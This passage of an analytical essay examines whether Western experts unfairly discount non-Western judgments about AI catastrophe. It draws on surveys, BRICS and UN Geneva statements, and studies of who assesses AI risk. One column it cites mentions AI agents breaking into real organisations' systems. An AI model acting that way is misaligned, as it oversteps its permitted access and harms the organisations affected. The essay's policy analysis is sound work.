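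Previous injustice can also make distrust reasonable. *Connecting epistemic injustice and justified belief in health-related conspiracies* (2020) argues that women whom doctors have disbelieved may rationally come to mistrust doctors and the health system, and that this can make it rational for them to believe conspiracy theories about health. A doctor who later meets such a patient may be right to reject what she says about a plot by drug companies, but he should not let that affect how he hears her description of her own pain.

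The case for a justified discount is stronger with climate skeptics. In *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, Leuschner draws on earlier work with Justin Biddle. They hold that climate skepticism can be epistemically problematic when it systematically refuses to tolerate risks to producers, such as the cost of regulating something harmless, while accepting risks to the public. Leuschner grants that it is reasonable to worry about wrongly disqualifying dissenters, but still defends a form of "targeting" dissent. Goldman's criteria also support a discount. He says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists, because they depend more heavily on a few leaders. A hearer who knows that many climate skeptics repeat a handful of sources, some with fossil fuel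 industry funding, can discount them for the same reason.

Some climate skeptics may have a fair complaint. A retired meteorologist who has worked through the data and doubts one estimate of future warming may find that colleagues call him a denier and stop reading. If they would have read the same analysis from someone without the label, they have discounted him because of the group they assume he belongs to. *Epistemic injustice in Climate Adaptation* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) discusses Indigenous peoples, whom planners often leave out even though they are especially vulnerable to climate change and have knowledge that would help communities adapt. They have both a stake and relevant knowledge, and many of them suffer other injustices too. The meteorologist's complaint would be narrower, since he has the knowledge but perhaps no more of a stake than anyone else.

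A long record of measurements and successful predictions, made by people who could check one another's work, justifies discounting what climate skeptics say. Neither side of the dispute over AI catastrophe has such a record, so it is hasty to compare a skeptic of AI catastrophe to a climate skeptic. It is equally hasty to treat a person who warns of catastrophe as a conspiracy theorist, since most such warnings concern accidents, competition and misplaced confidence, and don't depend on a secret plot.

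### Four questions to ask of a complaint

A complaint of testimonial injustice in the AI dispute has to survive four questions.

1. **Was there a discount?** The complainant must show that hearers gave a claim less weight than they would have given the same claim from someone else. That they disagreed with her, or replied rudely, is not enough. It also matters whether the claim was a report of harm, a probability or a ranking.
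2. **Was the discount larger than the evidence warranted?** Dependence on a shared source, a poor record on similar questions, lack of access to the facts, or an interest that would produce the same statement either way can all justify some discount. For forecasts of AI catastrophe the answer will often be uncertain.
3. **Did prejudice or an unfair structure cause it?** Fricker requires prejudice, while Elizabeth Anderson's broader view counts unfair structures too. An honest mistake or a shortage of time is neither.
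4. **Did it harm the speaker as a knower?** A government that ignores good advice harms itself, and perhaps its citizens. The adviser suffers an epistemic injustice only if the discount also diminishes her standing as a knower, for example by keeping her out of an inquiry to which she could have contributed. The wrong is graver if the decision affects her or if she already suffers from other injustices.

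## What do people outside the West say about AI risk?

Critics who say that Western experts discount the rest of the world's judgments about AI risk first have to establish what those judgments are. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people in Africa, Asia and Latin America about AI, but most of the questions concern jobs, daily life or trust, and very few concern catastrophe. The respondents have little in common beyond living outside Europe, North America and Australia. They include people in Japan and South Korea, which are rich countries, and in Kenya, where GDP per person is about $2,200 a year.

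### Concern, excitement and trust

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It covered 28,333 adults outside the United States in early 2025 and 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited.

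In these figures, several countries outside the West were about as concerned about AI as some Western ones. In Brazil, 48% of adults were more concerned than excited, close to the 50% in the United States and Italy. Argentina matched the United Kingdom at 39%, and Kenya matched Sweden at 31%. Few people were mainly concerned in Nigeria (24%) or India (19%), but even fewer were mainly excited (20% and 16%). Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

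Pollsters who ask about benefits find a clearer divide. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, presents a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, conducted in March and April 2025. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products and services make them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than others. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. Such feelings can change quickly. The share of Indians who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a year, the largest rise in any country, while the share who were excited rose by two points.

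In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. It asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents, for society and for the next generation (Dahlkamp 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Among Americans, 31% thought it would make society better and 40% worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* ranks the countries by the balance of "better" and "worse" answers about society. The United States and Canada were the most negative, and Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

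Brazil is among the most worried countries in one survey and among the most hopeful in another. The results are compatible, since a Brazilian can expect AI to benefit her country and still feel uneasy about its spread through her own life. But quoting only one survey as Brazilian opinion will mislead readers.

Trust in AI also varies by region. In *Ipsos Global Survey*, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) describe a 16-country poll they ran for Carleton University, Ipsos and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa said they trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Yet support for government regulation of AI was also strongest in the Middle East and Africa. People who trust a technology may still want it controlled, so high trust is poor evidence that they see no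 danger.

Fear of losing work to automation is widespread in Latin America. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed 48,403 people's answers to questions about losing jobs to robots or AI. The answers came from four waves of Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, in 16 countries between 2017 and 2023. Across the four waves, 45.6% agreed that jobs would be lost this way and 17.5% strongly agreed. People with less education were more fearful. Only the last wave followed the release of ChatGPT, so most of the answers concern an earlier idea of automation.

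A 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development and researchers from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge asked 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 about AI. It covered Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with the United Kingdom for comparison. The researchers describe the results in an article republished by the South African technology site Stuff. Nearly 80% of respondents expected AI to improve education and learning, and half expected it to improve their work and economic prospects within five years. But in each country, between 32% and 50% worried about its effect on their future income. Daily users were more worried than others, especially about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Most respondents saw AI safety as more a problem of governance than of technology, and an overwhelming majority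 wanted governments to set the rules.

### Differences within regions

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* deals more directly with risk. The research consultancy surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025. It asked how serious a global problem they considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and published the share of Generation Z, its youngest respondents, who answered "very serious". The table shows those figures alongside two results from Poushter and colleagues, who surveyed adults of all ages.

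| Country | More concerned than excited (all adults) | Dangers of AI "very serious" (Generation Z) | Have heard a lot about AI (all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% | 45% |
| Australia | 49% | 34% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% | 22% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 39% | 18% |
| Kenya | 31% | 34% | 12% |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| Japan | 28% | 12% | 53% |
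| Nigeria | 24% | 28% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 40% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% | 21% |

India has nearly the lowest figure in the first column and ties for the highest in the second. Italy's figures are almost the reverse. Age alone is unlikely to explain India's position, because young adults tend to be more enthusiastic about AI than older people. The difference between the questions probably explains part of it, since someone can think AI is a grave problem for the world without feeling that it threatens their own daily life.

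In GlobeScan's survey, a gap of a few points between two countries may be due to chance, because an average of about 970 people took part in each market and only some of them belonged to Generation Z. The gap between India and Japan is too large to be due to chance. Young people in India and Indonesia were about three times as likely to call AI's dangers very serious as those in Japan, Thailand (12%) or China (13%). The figures ranged from 20% in Morocco to 39% in South Africa, and from 13% in Italy to 31% in Poland, so knowing someone's continent is little help in guessing how dangerous they think AI is.

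People within one country can also be deeply divided. Cremaschi and colleagues found that Brazilians were much more likely than other Latin Americans to choose one of the two extreme answers about robots and jobs. Poushter and colleagues found that 46% of Israeli adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. They also found that in many countries women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned. Neither Israel nor Brazil has a single national view that one person could report to a panel.

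### Who answers, and in what words

Online surveys miss the large part of the population in poorer countries that is not online. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries over the internet. More than 80% of the employees who responded in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Stanford HAI cautions that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, and that figures for whole populations instead show AI use rising with national income.

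Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* addresses part of this worry. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more positive about it, even after the researchers controlled for age and education. That adjustment helps, but it cannot capture the views of people the survey did not reach. Rural graduates who are seldom online, for example, may think differently about AI from urban graduates who are online all day.

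The Pew results suggest that an online sample will tend to make a poor country look more hopeful about AI than it is. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education tended to be more concerned than excited, and that people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil, which may be one reason it found so few people there who were mainly excited. The tendency isn't uniform, since GlobeScan's young Indian respondents were also online and were among the most alarmed in the world.

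The survey of young adults has a similar weakness, because two-thirds of its respondents used AI every day. A year or so earlier, Pew had found that only 14% of Kenyans and 20% of Nigerians under 35 had heard a lot about AI. Use has spread since then, but the difference suggests that the survey reached many unusually keen users. Its findings are good evidence about young people who use AI heavily, but weaker evidence about other young people.

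Awareness of AI is higher in richer countries. In the Pew data, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In India and Kenya, fewer than half of adults had heard even a little. Many people also gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. The three published answers add up to 98% in the United States but only 74% in India, so about a quarter of Indians chose none of them. This is partly why only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. Among those who chose an answer, the share was about 26%.

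Low AI use in a country is not enough reason to ignore its polls. Gallup tested questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, and found that many people who did not use AI gave thoughtful answers. One Indian non-user explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Gallup still plans to check how well non-users understand the questions and whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers in different places. A person who has never used a chatbot may also have a well-founded opinion about whether her government can control a powerful company, which is relevant to AI risk.

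Translation adds to the uncertainty. The words used for "concerned", "nervous" and "very serious" may be stronger or weaker in Hindi or Swahili than in English, so a pollster who finds a difference between two countries cannot always tell whether it reflects opinion or translation. Wording can also matter within a single survey, as in the Latin American data. In 2017 Latinobarómetro asked whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created. The next year it asked whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and in 2020 and 2023 it asked about the respondent's own job within ten years. In 2018 about 84% agreed or strongly agreed and no one strongly disagreed, a result odd enough that the answer options may also have changed. Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four questions as equivalent in their model but acknowledge that the change in wording may account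 for part of the later fall in agreement.

### Extinction and loss of control

None of these results shows how many people outside the West expect an AI catastrophe. A shop worker in São Paulo may fear for her job and find talk of extinction absurd. An engineer in Seoul may be delighted with AI in his daily life and still see a 5% chance that it will end in disaster. Judgments about AI can be reports of harm, forecasts or rankings of priorities, and none of the surveys captures all three. Latinobarómetro asked mainly for a forecast, but about employment rather than catastrophe. GlobeScan's question about serious problems produces something close to a ranking. Pew asked how people feel about AI, which doesn't fit any of these categories.

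Pollsters have asked people in Western countries about likely causes of human extinction, and YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that AI ranked low on the list in August 2025. Comparable polls elsewhere seem to be scarce. In *What does the public think about AI?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, reviewed public opinion surveys, mainly from North America and Europe. It warned against generalising from them and called for similar reviews of other parts of the world.

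Public First polled people in 15 countries, including seven emerging economies: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Just over a third of all respondents placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control". It gives no figures for that fear by country, so its report doesn't show whether the fear is as common in the emerging economies as in the richer countries.

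Hampson and colleagues found that about half of their respondents had confidence in AI built for a single task, such as translation or filtering spam, and that confidence fell when people heard "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". They suggest that these terms evoke machines beyond human control, which is plausible. But the result combines all 16 countries, and people can lose confidence in AI without believing that disaster is likely.

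Both sides of the dispute lack direct evidence of what people outside the West think about AI catastrophe. A critic who says people in the Global South regard catastrophe as a distraction is attributing to them a view that almost no one has asked them about. An expert worried about AI risk makes a similar mistake if he treats answers about "loss of control" in a global poll as support for his own forecast.

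### Governments and the hope of leapfrogging

People who describe fear of AI catastrophe as Western often have governments in mind. In September 2026 the leaders of the eleven BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Ethiopia) met in New Delhi and unanimously adopted a 140-point joint statement, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). In its main passage on AI, quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), the leaders say that the technology "presents immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". They call for international cooperation to widen access to AI, make it safe, secure and reliable, and mitigate "potential risks", which the passage does not name. Elsewhere they linked AI to electricity grids, finance,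 manufacturing and intellectual property, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026).

At about the same time, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, called for companies to slow the pace at which they make AI models more capable. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) compared the two events and concluded that, while the West worries about extinction, the rest of the world is more interested in getting access to AI. It explained that developing countries hope to skip whole stages of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks.

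Some institutions encourage that hope. Nairametrics' *World Bank tells developing economies to stop chasing big AI models* (2026) quotes the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that AI has thrown developing economies "a lifeline". The bank estimates that AI could substantially raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in those economies, close to the 18.7% in rich ones, and that workers there face a much lower risk of automation. The bank is based in Washington, however, and many Latin American workers evidently fear otherwise. According to Stuff, most of the young adults in the ten-country survey recognised that leapfrogging would not happen until they had cheaper data, better connections and AI tools that suited their languages and lives.

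The declaration shows what eleven governments could all accept, so it may leave out a worry that one of them holds strongly. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies in his speech at the same summit. He told the other leaders to "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". Governments may also stress access for reasons that have little to do with how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the same appeal, Amodei asked Washington to further restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and he wanted any slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. Leaders of countries outside that alliance could take the danger seriously and still distrust the proposal.

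A government's statements also do not show what its public thinks. Poushter and colleagues at Pew found that 89% of Indian adults trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. That trust may lead many Indians to accept their government's policy, but the survey did not ask whether they agreed with it. Several BRICS members are not democracies, so their governments' statements are even weaker evidence of public opinion.

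### Is fear of catastrophe a Western view?

The claim that worry about AI catastrophe is Western is most plausible as a description of what governments emphasise in public. It has little support as a description of public opinion. Young people in India, Indonesia and South Africa were about as likely as young Americans to call the dangers of AI very serious, and people in Western countries do not rank AI high among the likely causes of extinction. The label "Western" may be fair if it refers to where the best-known arguments about catastrophe first became prominent, but that is not evidence of who finds those arguments convincing or whether they are sound.

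The claim also leaves out disagreement within countries. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) faulted the declaration for offering no restraint on the most powerful AI systems. He was sceptical of predictions of extinction and thought that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst case. But he argued that recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems were reason enough to act. He wrote that India should seek a temporary and verifiable agreement to slow development and pair it with wider access to AI, so that a pause would not "freeze the existing hierarchy". This demand for both access and restraint does not fit a simple contrast between Western fear and non-Western hope. Other non-Western authors go further and warn of catastrophe.

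Expert views also need separate evidence. In the United States, according to Stanford HAI, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. If the gap can be 50 percentage points in one country, a poll of Kenyan or Brazilian adults is a poor guide to what AI researchers in Nairobi or São Paulo think. Judging whether Western experts give those researchers enough credit requires looking at what the researchers have written and how others have responded to it.

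## Do Western experts give non-Western judgments too little credit?

Critics can make a strong case that Western experts do give non-Western judgments too little credit. A small group of researchers, most of them in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, defined existential catastrophe and identified the dangers that might cause one. They speak on behalf of humanity, and governments listen to them. Yet most people may not share these researchers' values, and the researchers have seldom asked people in places like Lagos or Lahore what dangers they see. If so, the researchers may give most of the world's judgments too little weight without ever having considered and rejected any of them.

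### Whose values define the catastrophe?

Two researchers inside the field made the argument about values. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They call the outlook on which others founded the field the "techno-utopian approach", and say that it combines three beliefs:

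- **Transhumanism:** there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, for instance as enhanced humans or digital minds.
- **Total utilitarianism:** we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, so it is good to add happy people, whoever they are.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effect on the very distant future.

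Cremer and Kemp present this as an ideal type that few authors accept in full, but they think the field's best-known books rely on much of it.

These values are part of how the danger is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers contain the standard definitions, defines an existential risk as anything that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He includes a failure to reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this strange.

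The same values affect how much priority people give to preventing extinction, even when they agree on how likely it is. Suppose a policy would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the policy saves 8,000 lives on average. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still come to exist if humanity never leaves Earth. If we count them too, the policy saves ten billion lives on average, which is more than everyone now alive. A health minister in Dhaka who counts only people alive today can prefer to buy a vaccine that saves 100,000 children without being mistaken about AI.

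There is little evidence that these values are rare. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were male. Neither survey shows what Indonesians or Nigerians think about the distant future, and an association's membership is a poor guide to who would agree with its ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They want researchers to find out through surveys and organised public deliberation.

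Cremer and Kemp object that people who say "we" on behalf of humanity may accept risks that others would refuse. They do not conclude that the techno-utopian approach is false, and the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) repeats that representativeness does not settle whether a view is right. They illustrate the objection with *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats AI as the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years but recommends research towards a safe form of very general AI, rather than delaying or stopping its development. That example is weaker than it was in 2021, since many people who fear catastrophe now want development to slow down. Another of their examples, which has aged better, is Bostrom's argument that some future technologies may require extreme and ubiquitous surveillance, which some people would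 find reassuring and others horrifying.

Cremer and Kemp frame this as a problem of democracy. Their concern applies within the West too, because most people in England and California are not transhumanists and have as little say in the field as ordinary people elsewhere. To argue from this that experts give non-Western judgments too little credit, a critic has to add evidence about where the experts work and whom they consult.

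### The case for a specialised minority

People who fear AI catastrophe can defend themselves by comparison with volcanologists, who are also few, unrepresentative and unusually interested in their subject. Nobody thinks this a reason to ignore volcanologists when a volcano is about to erupt. If most people neglect a danger, the first to study it are bound to be a minority, and they can't wait for their field to resemble humanity before they raise the alarm. Almost any expert committee with power also fits the definition of an elite that Cremer and Kemp borrow, which is a group that has decision-making powers and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce.

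This defence works well for estimates of probability. Whether people could lose control of an AI system does not depend on whether the researcher is a utilitarian. The defence works less well for deciding what should count as a catastrophe and what people should give up to prevent one, because those answers depend on values. Cremer and Kemp would separate these tasks, so that researchers could study the chance of extinction without first agreeing on why it would be bad or what kind of society is best. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, so forecasters who consider only that outcome largely escape their criticism.

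Values and background can still influence a forecast indirectly. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers often rank AI above dangers for which there is far more data, such as climate change, because they can tell a more complete story about how AI might kill everyone. Such stories depend on imagination, which is shaped by experience. Someone who has lived through the collapse of a state might think of different routes to disaster from someone who has spent ten years training AI models. This is a reason to consult a wider range of people even about probabilities, though not a reason to assume that their estimates would be lower.

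The volcano comparison also leaves out power. By 2021 the field's ideas had appeared in a report by the UN secretary-general, and the British prime minister had referred to Ord. Open Philanthropy, an American funder established by billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. This much influence would not make a volcanologist less reliable about the volcano, but the villagers could fairly object if she decided which villages to evacuate without asking them.

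### What delegates said in Geneva

Governments had a chance to raise such objections at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries.

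In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, who works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and is helping to develop Kenya's AI policy, picked out three speakers from the session on safety. She reported that a delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and Costa Rica's science minister linked the concentration of AI infrastructure to a concentration of evidence about risk. The UN's transcript of the session, *Thematic discussion 3*, confirms most of her account, though it was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record.

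Pakistan's criticism was the most direct. Its minister for information technology, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told the session that "most of the world has no voice" in the national safety institutes and frameworks through which a few states and firms set standards. *AI systems must be developed, used in full compliance with international law*, a report by Pakistan's national news agency, APP, adds that she wanted developing countries to be able to test AI systems themselves instead of relying on others' assurances. Her speech to the whole Dialogue a day earlier had focused instead on a call for investment in infrastructure, talent and shared computing to close a "capability divide", according to Pakistan's Ministry of IT and Telecommunication (2026).

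Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, cited figures showing that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. She also said the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips, and China another 15%. She argued that those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure, which languages they test and which institutions they trust to certify that a system is safe. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone being prejudiced, and it doesn't separate Western from non-Western countries, since China is among the powerful and most of Europe is not.

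The South African demand is harder to confirm because the words Orembo reports do not appear in the United Nations transcript. In it, the delegate asks for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance" and credits existing frameworks, including those of the EU and the OECD, with a critical role in establishing a shared baseline. However, the transcription software may have missed a passage, since the text jumps from AI in defence to a warning that governance "otherwise" risks reinforcing inequality.

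None of these speakers, as the UN and APP reported their speeches, denied that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They wanted a part in producing and judging the evidence. Orembo calls the dangers of the most advanced models "legitimate concerns", but she complains that international bodies measure them while neglecting harms from ordinary systems already in use.

One speaker in the session read a statement on behalf of Geetha Raju, of the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology. He said she could not get a visa at short notice, and called this a demonstration of how hard it is for people from the "Third World" to take part. The audience heard her statement, but she could not answer questions or speak to anyone afterwards.

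### The joint civil society statement

On 3 July, three days before the Dialogue opened, two networks of campaigning organisations issued a joint statement (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). The first network has 45 organisations and the second has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. The statement, published in full in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), comes closer than the ministers' speeches to alleging that non-Western judgments are unfairly discounted. It lists human rights violations, damage to democracy, environmental abuse and discrimination in public services, and says that these harms "remain consistently ignored and underplayed in international consensus declarations".

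The statement does not name any of those declarations, so readers cannot easily check the accusation. It concerns harms that people have already suffered or can see coming, and does not address how likely a catastrophe is. The two networks still want governments to guard against future dangers. They ask governments to adopt the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full proof is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. They also want a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

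After the Dialogue, the same two networks joined three other coalitions in a report on it, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked for bans or moratoria on several uses of AI, including systems that would meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Risk-concerned experts ask for much the same thing. It is a misreading to cite these organisations as evidence that the Global South regards catastrophe as a distraction.

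The Dialogue gave prominence to developing countries' priorities. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found emerging agreement on four subjects: AI's promise for development, the gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights (especially those of children), and international cooperation. Loss of control and extinction are not on the list, so people who think catastrophe should come first had more reason to feel overlooked in Geneva than the South Centre did. But the Dialogue only discusses AI, and does not test models or write the technical assessments that many governments use.

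### Who sits on the bodies that assess risk

The International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition came out in 2026, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a British minister told the Geneva session that her government provides its secretariat. More than 30 governments and international bodies have nominated members of its expert advisory panel, including the non-Western governments of Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. But the panel advises on a text that Bengio and a smaller group of writers prepare, and a seat on it does not show how much difference a member's advice makes. Measuring that would require comparing what, say, the Kenyan member wrote about a draft with what the writers did in response.

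The network of AI safety institutes has a narrower membership. The institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, often before release and under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. When the network began work in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and no members came from Latin America or South Asia. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom chairs it. Orembo wrote in July 2026 that very few countries from the Global South took part.

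She blames non-members as well as members. Countries outside the network, she writes, "deny themselves" the chance to shape the agenda and to test foreign systems that may be safe where companies first release them but unsafe elsewhere. An institute needs money, specialists and access to models, and many governments lack all three. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research studio Digital Futures Lab in Goa, told a Geneva audience that this lack of oversight capacity was "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all.

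Members have made some effort to look beyond English. A researcher from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told the Geneva session about a joint exercise in which each country tested large language models in different languages and compared results. She thought the combined evidence was richer than anything one country could have produced. Even so, people whose language no member speaks depend on a member choosing to test it.

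### A study that uses Fricker's vocabulary

Most of these critics do not mention epistemic injustice, but Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues do. They analysed nearly 6,000 publications on AI ethics from 1960 to 2024 and presented the results in *Distributive Epistemic Injustice in AI Ethics* at FAccT 2025, a leading academic conference on the ethics of computing. According to Gates Cambridge's summary, *Global South voices 'marginalised in AI Ethics'* (2025), 44 of the 50 most productive institutions are in Europe or North America, four are in Australia and two are in Asia. None is in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa.

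Safir and colleagues argue that this imbalance sustains itself. Experts in the Global North cite one another and write papers together, and these citations and collaborations serve as proof of their expertise. A scholar in Dakar outside these circles starts with fewer recognised signs of expertise. Meanwhile, the field presents principles shaped by a few regions as universal. The word "distributive" fits David Coady's view of credibility as a good to be shared out.

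If the argument is right, readers are likely to give outsiders too little credibility and insiders too much, because twenty papers by people who share co-authors and cite the same work may look like twenty independent opinions.

The study has two limits as evidence about the dispute over AI catastrophe. First, it counts publications, and a university may publish little because it has few staff and little money. That shortage may well be unjust, but it does not show that readers believe a paper from Dakar less than they would the same paper from Boston. Second, the study covers AI ethics, a field that includes many critics of talk about extinction, so if geographical concentration is a fault, both sides share it.

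Research on biased AI has the same problem. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analyzed 692 publications on the subject and found that the work supplying the most widely used concepts of fairness was the most concentrated in a few countries and institutions. It also cites Alberto and colleagues, who studied research on fairness in medical AI and found that 82.2% of authors came from high-income countries, where roughly a sixth of the world's people live. Papers from richer countries also received disproportionately many citations. This citation gap is slightly closer to evidence of a discount, because researchers choose what to cite. But they may also cite a paper because it is better, appeared in a prominent journal, or was written by someone they met at a conference.

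### Not asked, not believed, or outvoted

The critics' complaint could mean that nobody asked people outside the West, that experts heard them but did not believe them, or that experts believed them but others set the priorities. Four questions have different answers in each case: whether experts discount non-Western judgments, by how much, why, and what harm this does.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that non-Western experts are not asked for their judgments. Few Southern countries belong to the network, the most productive institutions are clustered in a few regions, and people have missed meetings because they couldn't get visas. Nobody has discounted these experts' testimony in the ordinary sense, because nobody has received it. Fricker calls it pre-emptive testimonial injustice when prejudice keeps hearers from asking for someone's word at all.

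Whether Western experts neglect non-Western judgments more than the evidence warrants depends on the claim. Someone studying how a model behaves in Swahili has no good reason to leave out Swahili speakers. It is less clear what forecasters lose by not polling the Kenyan public about extinction, but they may lose a lot by not reading Kenyan researchers.

The known barriers to non-Western participation are mostly money, distance, immigration rules and professional networks. These can amount to a structural injustice in Elizabeth Anderson's sense, but so far the evidence does not show the prejudice that Fricker requires. Either way, people are harmed as knowers if the barriers keep them out of an inquiry they could contribute to.

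**Not being believed** is the classic form of testimonial injustice, and documented cases are scarce. Orembo, the joint statement, and the three delegates' reported speeches do not identify anyone whose judgment about AI catastrophe experts believed less because of where that person came from. A convincing case would need a close comparison, such as reviewers rejecting a Brazilian researcher's argument that catastrophe is unlikely and then accepting the same argument from someone at Stanford.

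The scarcity of documented cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because reviewers and drafting committees mostly work in private, and the people they turn down seldom learn how others were treated. An experiment could test whether Western experts discount non-Western judgments by showing them identical forecasts under different names. It should include warnings of catastrophe as well as doubts about it, since an expert in Nairobi who thinks catastrophe likely might also be disbelieved.

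Western experts might also trust people from outside the West only on questions about their own countries. Orembo wants African institutions that can produce "safety evidence from African contexts", but Western experts could accept that evidence and still assume that only laboratories in California and London can judge the models. She seems aware of this risk, because she also wants Kenya to be able to evaluate imported frontier systems.

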